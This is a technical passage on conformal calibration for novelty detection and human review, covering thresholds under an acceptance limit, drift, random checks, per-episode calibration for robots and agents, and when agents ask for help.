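The operator sets a limit on the novel acceptance rate, for example 5%. After each label, the system picks the most permissive threshold at which the estimated rate plus a margin for sampling error stays within the limit. The margin must be valid at every threshold and at all times, because the system rechecks the data after each input. At first it has seen too few novel inputs for any threshold to qualify, so people examine every input. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured the length of this phase in simulations.

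| Novel share | Inputs before the first usable threshold | Novel inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The last column, the product of the first two, is nearly constant. The system needs about 354 novel inputs, however long they take to arrive. At a 1% share, people would have to examine about 35,000 inputs before the classifier could answer any by itself.

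The method copes well with a change in the share of novel inputs, because a limit on novel acceptance does not involve π. A change in the kind of novelty moves the threshold, however, and labels from before the change then distort the estimate. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use only the most recent novel inputs, and conclude that the novelty has changed when the estimated rate of novel acceptance minus the margin exceeds the limit. In the cautious version, the system then discards its labels and sends every input to people again, which at a 10% share would mean roughly another 3,500 inputs.

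Their windows held 5,000 or more novel inputs. Collecting 5,000 takes 25,000 inputs at the 20% novel share in their experiments, but 500,000 at a 1% share, so the window would adapt very slowly. A smaller window would adapt faster, but its margin would be wider and the threshold stricter.

Yamada and colleagues extended the method to retrain the novelty score from the same labels. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and the energy score as the initial score, this raised the known acceptance rate by more than 40% while keeping the novel acceptance rate below 5%. When the novel images changed from far to near, the novel acceptance rate exceeded 5% for a while because the new images were harder to tell from the known ones. It stayed within the limit when they changed from near to far. The proofs in both papers cover only novelty that stays the same, and the experiments use narrower margins than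 the proofs require.

Random checks can also supply the outcomes for adaptive conformal updates. If each answer is checked with probability p, the operator counts a failure found in a check as 1/p failures and an unchecked answer as none. The failure count is then right on average, but with p = 0.2 each failure found moves the threshold about five times as far as it would if every answer were checked.

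### Systems that act in sequences

A robot or software agent makes many decisions in one episode, such as a delivery or a booking, and any of them may trigger a request for help. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary steps and the steps are independent, it interrupts 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of ordinary 50-step episodes. To interrupt only 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. Steps in one episode are usually related, so the true figure depends on how alarms cluster.

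An early method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, did not account for this problem. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) set the threshold at the mean uncertainty on training data plus one standard deviation. In two simple games, this rule detected unfamiliar situations fairly well when an ensemble of networks estimated the uncertainty, with F1 scores of up to 0.958. But if the uncertainties followed a bell curve, the rule would flag 16% of ordinary steps, and almost every 50-step episode would contain a false alarm.

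The operator can avoid assumptions about how the steps are related by calibrating on whole episodes:

1. Record n ordinary episodes and note the highest score in each.
2. Set the threshold from the ranks of these n maxima, as in split conformal calibration.
3. Ask for help at the first step whose score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the episodes' maximum scores. The probability of a false alarm in a new ordinary episode is then at most 5%. This bound covers only the first request for help, because a person who steps in changes what happens next. The operator also has to measure the novel share as a fraction of episodes, not steps. If 1% of steps are novel, 39% of 50-step episodes contain at least one novel step when those steps occur independently, but only 1% do when they fill whole episodes.

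*FailureSpot* (2026) similarly calibrates on whole episodes, for robots whose control models take in images and instructions. It uses successful runs to build a threshold that varies over time, since some phases of a normal run produce higher scores than others. The calibration runs come from tasks seen in training and the test runs come from unseen tasks, a change in inputs that the conformal guarantee does not cover. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on normal and on failing moments. It weights both equally, however often each occurs, so it cannot show the effect of a different share of failing moments.

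*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal sets to decide when a robot should consult its user. A model evaluates the robot's possible actions several times per task, and the set should contain the right action with a chosen probability. This guarantee also depends on new tasks being like the calibration tasks.

Language-model agents can hand a difficult step to a larger model instead of a person. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) trains a hand-off rule so that its confidence is accurate on average over a validation set. The paper notes that this does not bound the chance of a wrong hand-off on a given input. It adds that a conformal guarantee would require the steps to be exchangeable, which the method neither checks nor assumes.

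A per-episode guarantee limits how often an agent asks for help needlessly, but the fraction of its requests that are justified still depends on the share of novel episodes. Suppose an agent asks for help in 5% of ordinary episodes and 80% of novel ones. About one in seven of its requests is justified when 1% of episodes are novel, compared with almost two in three when 10% are. Users who learn to dismiss requests while the share is low may keep dismissing them after it rises, when more of them are justified.
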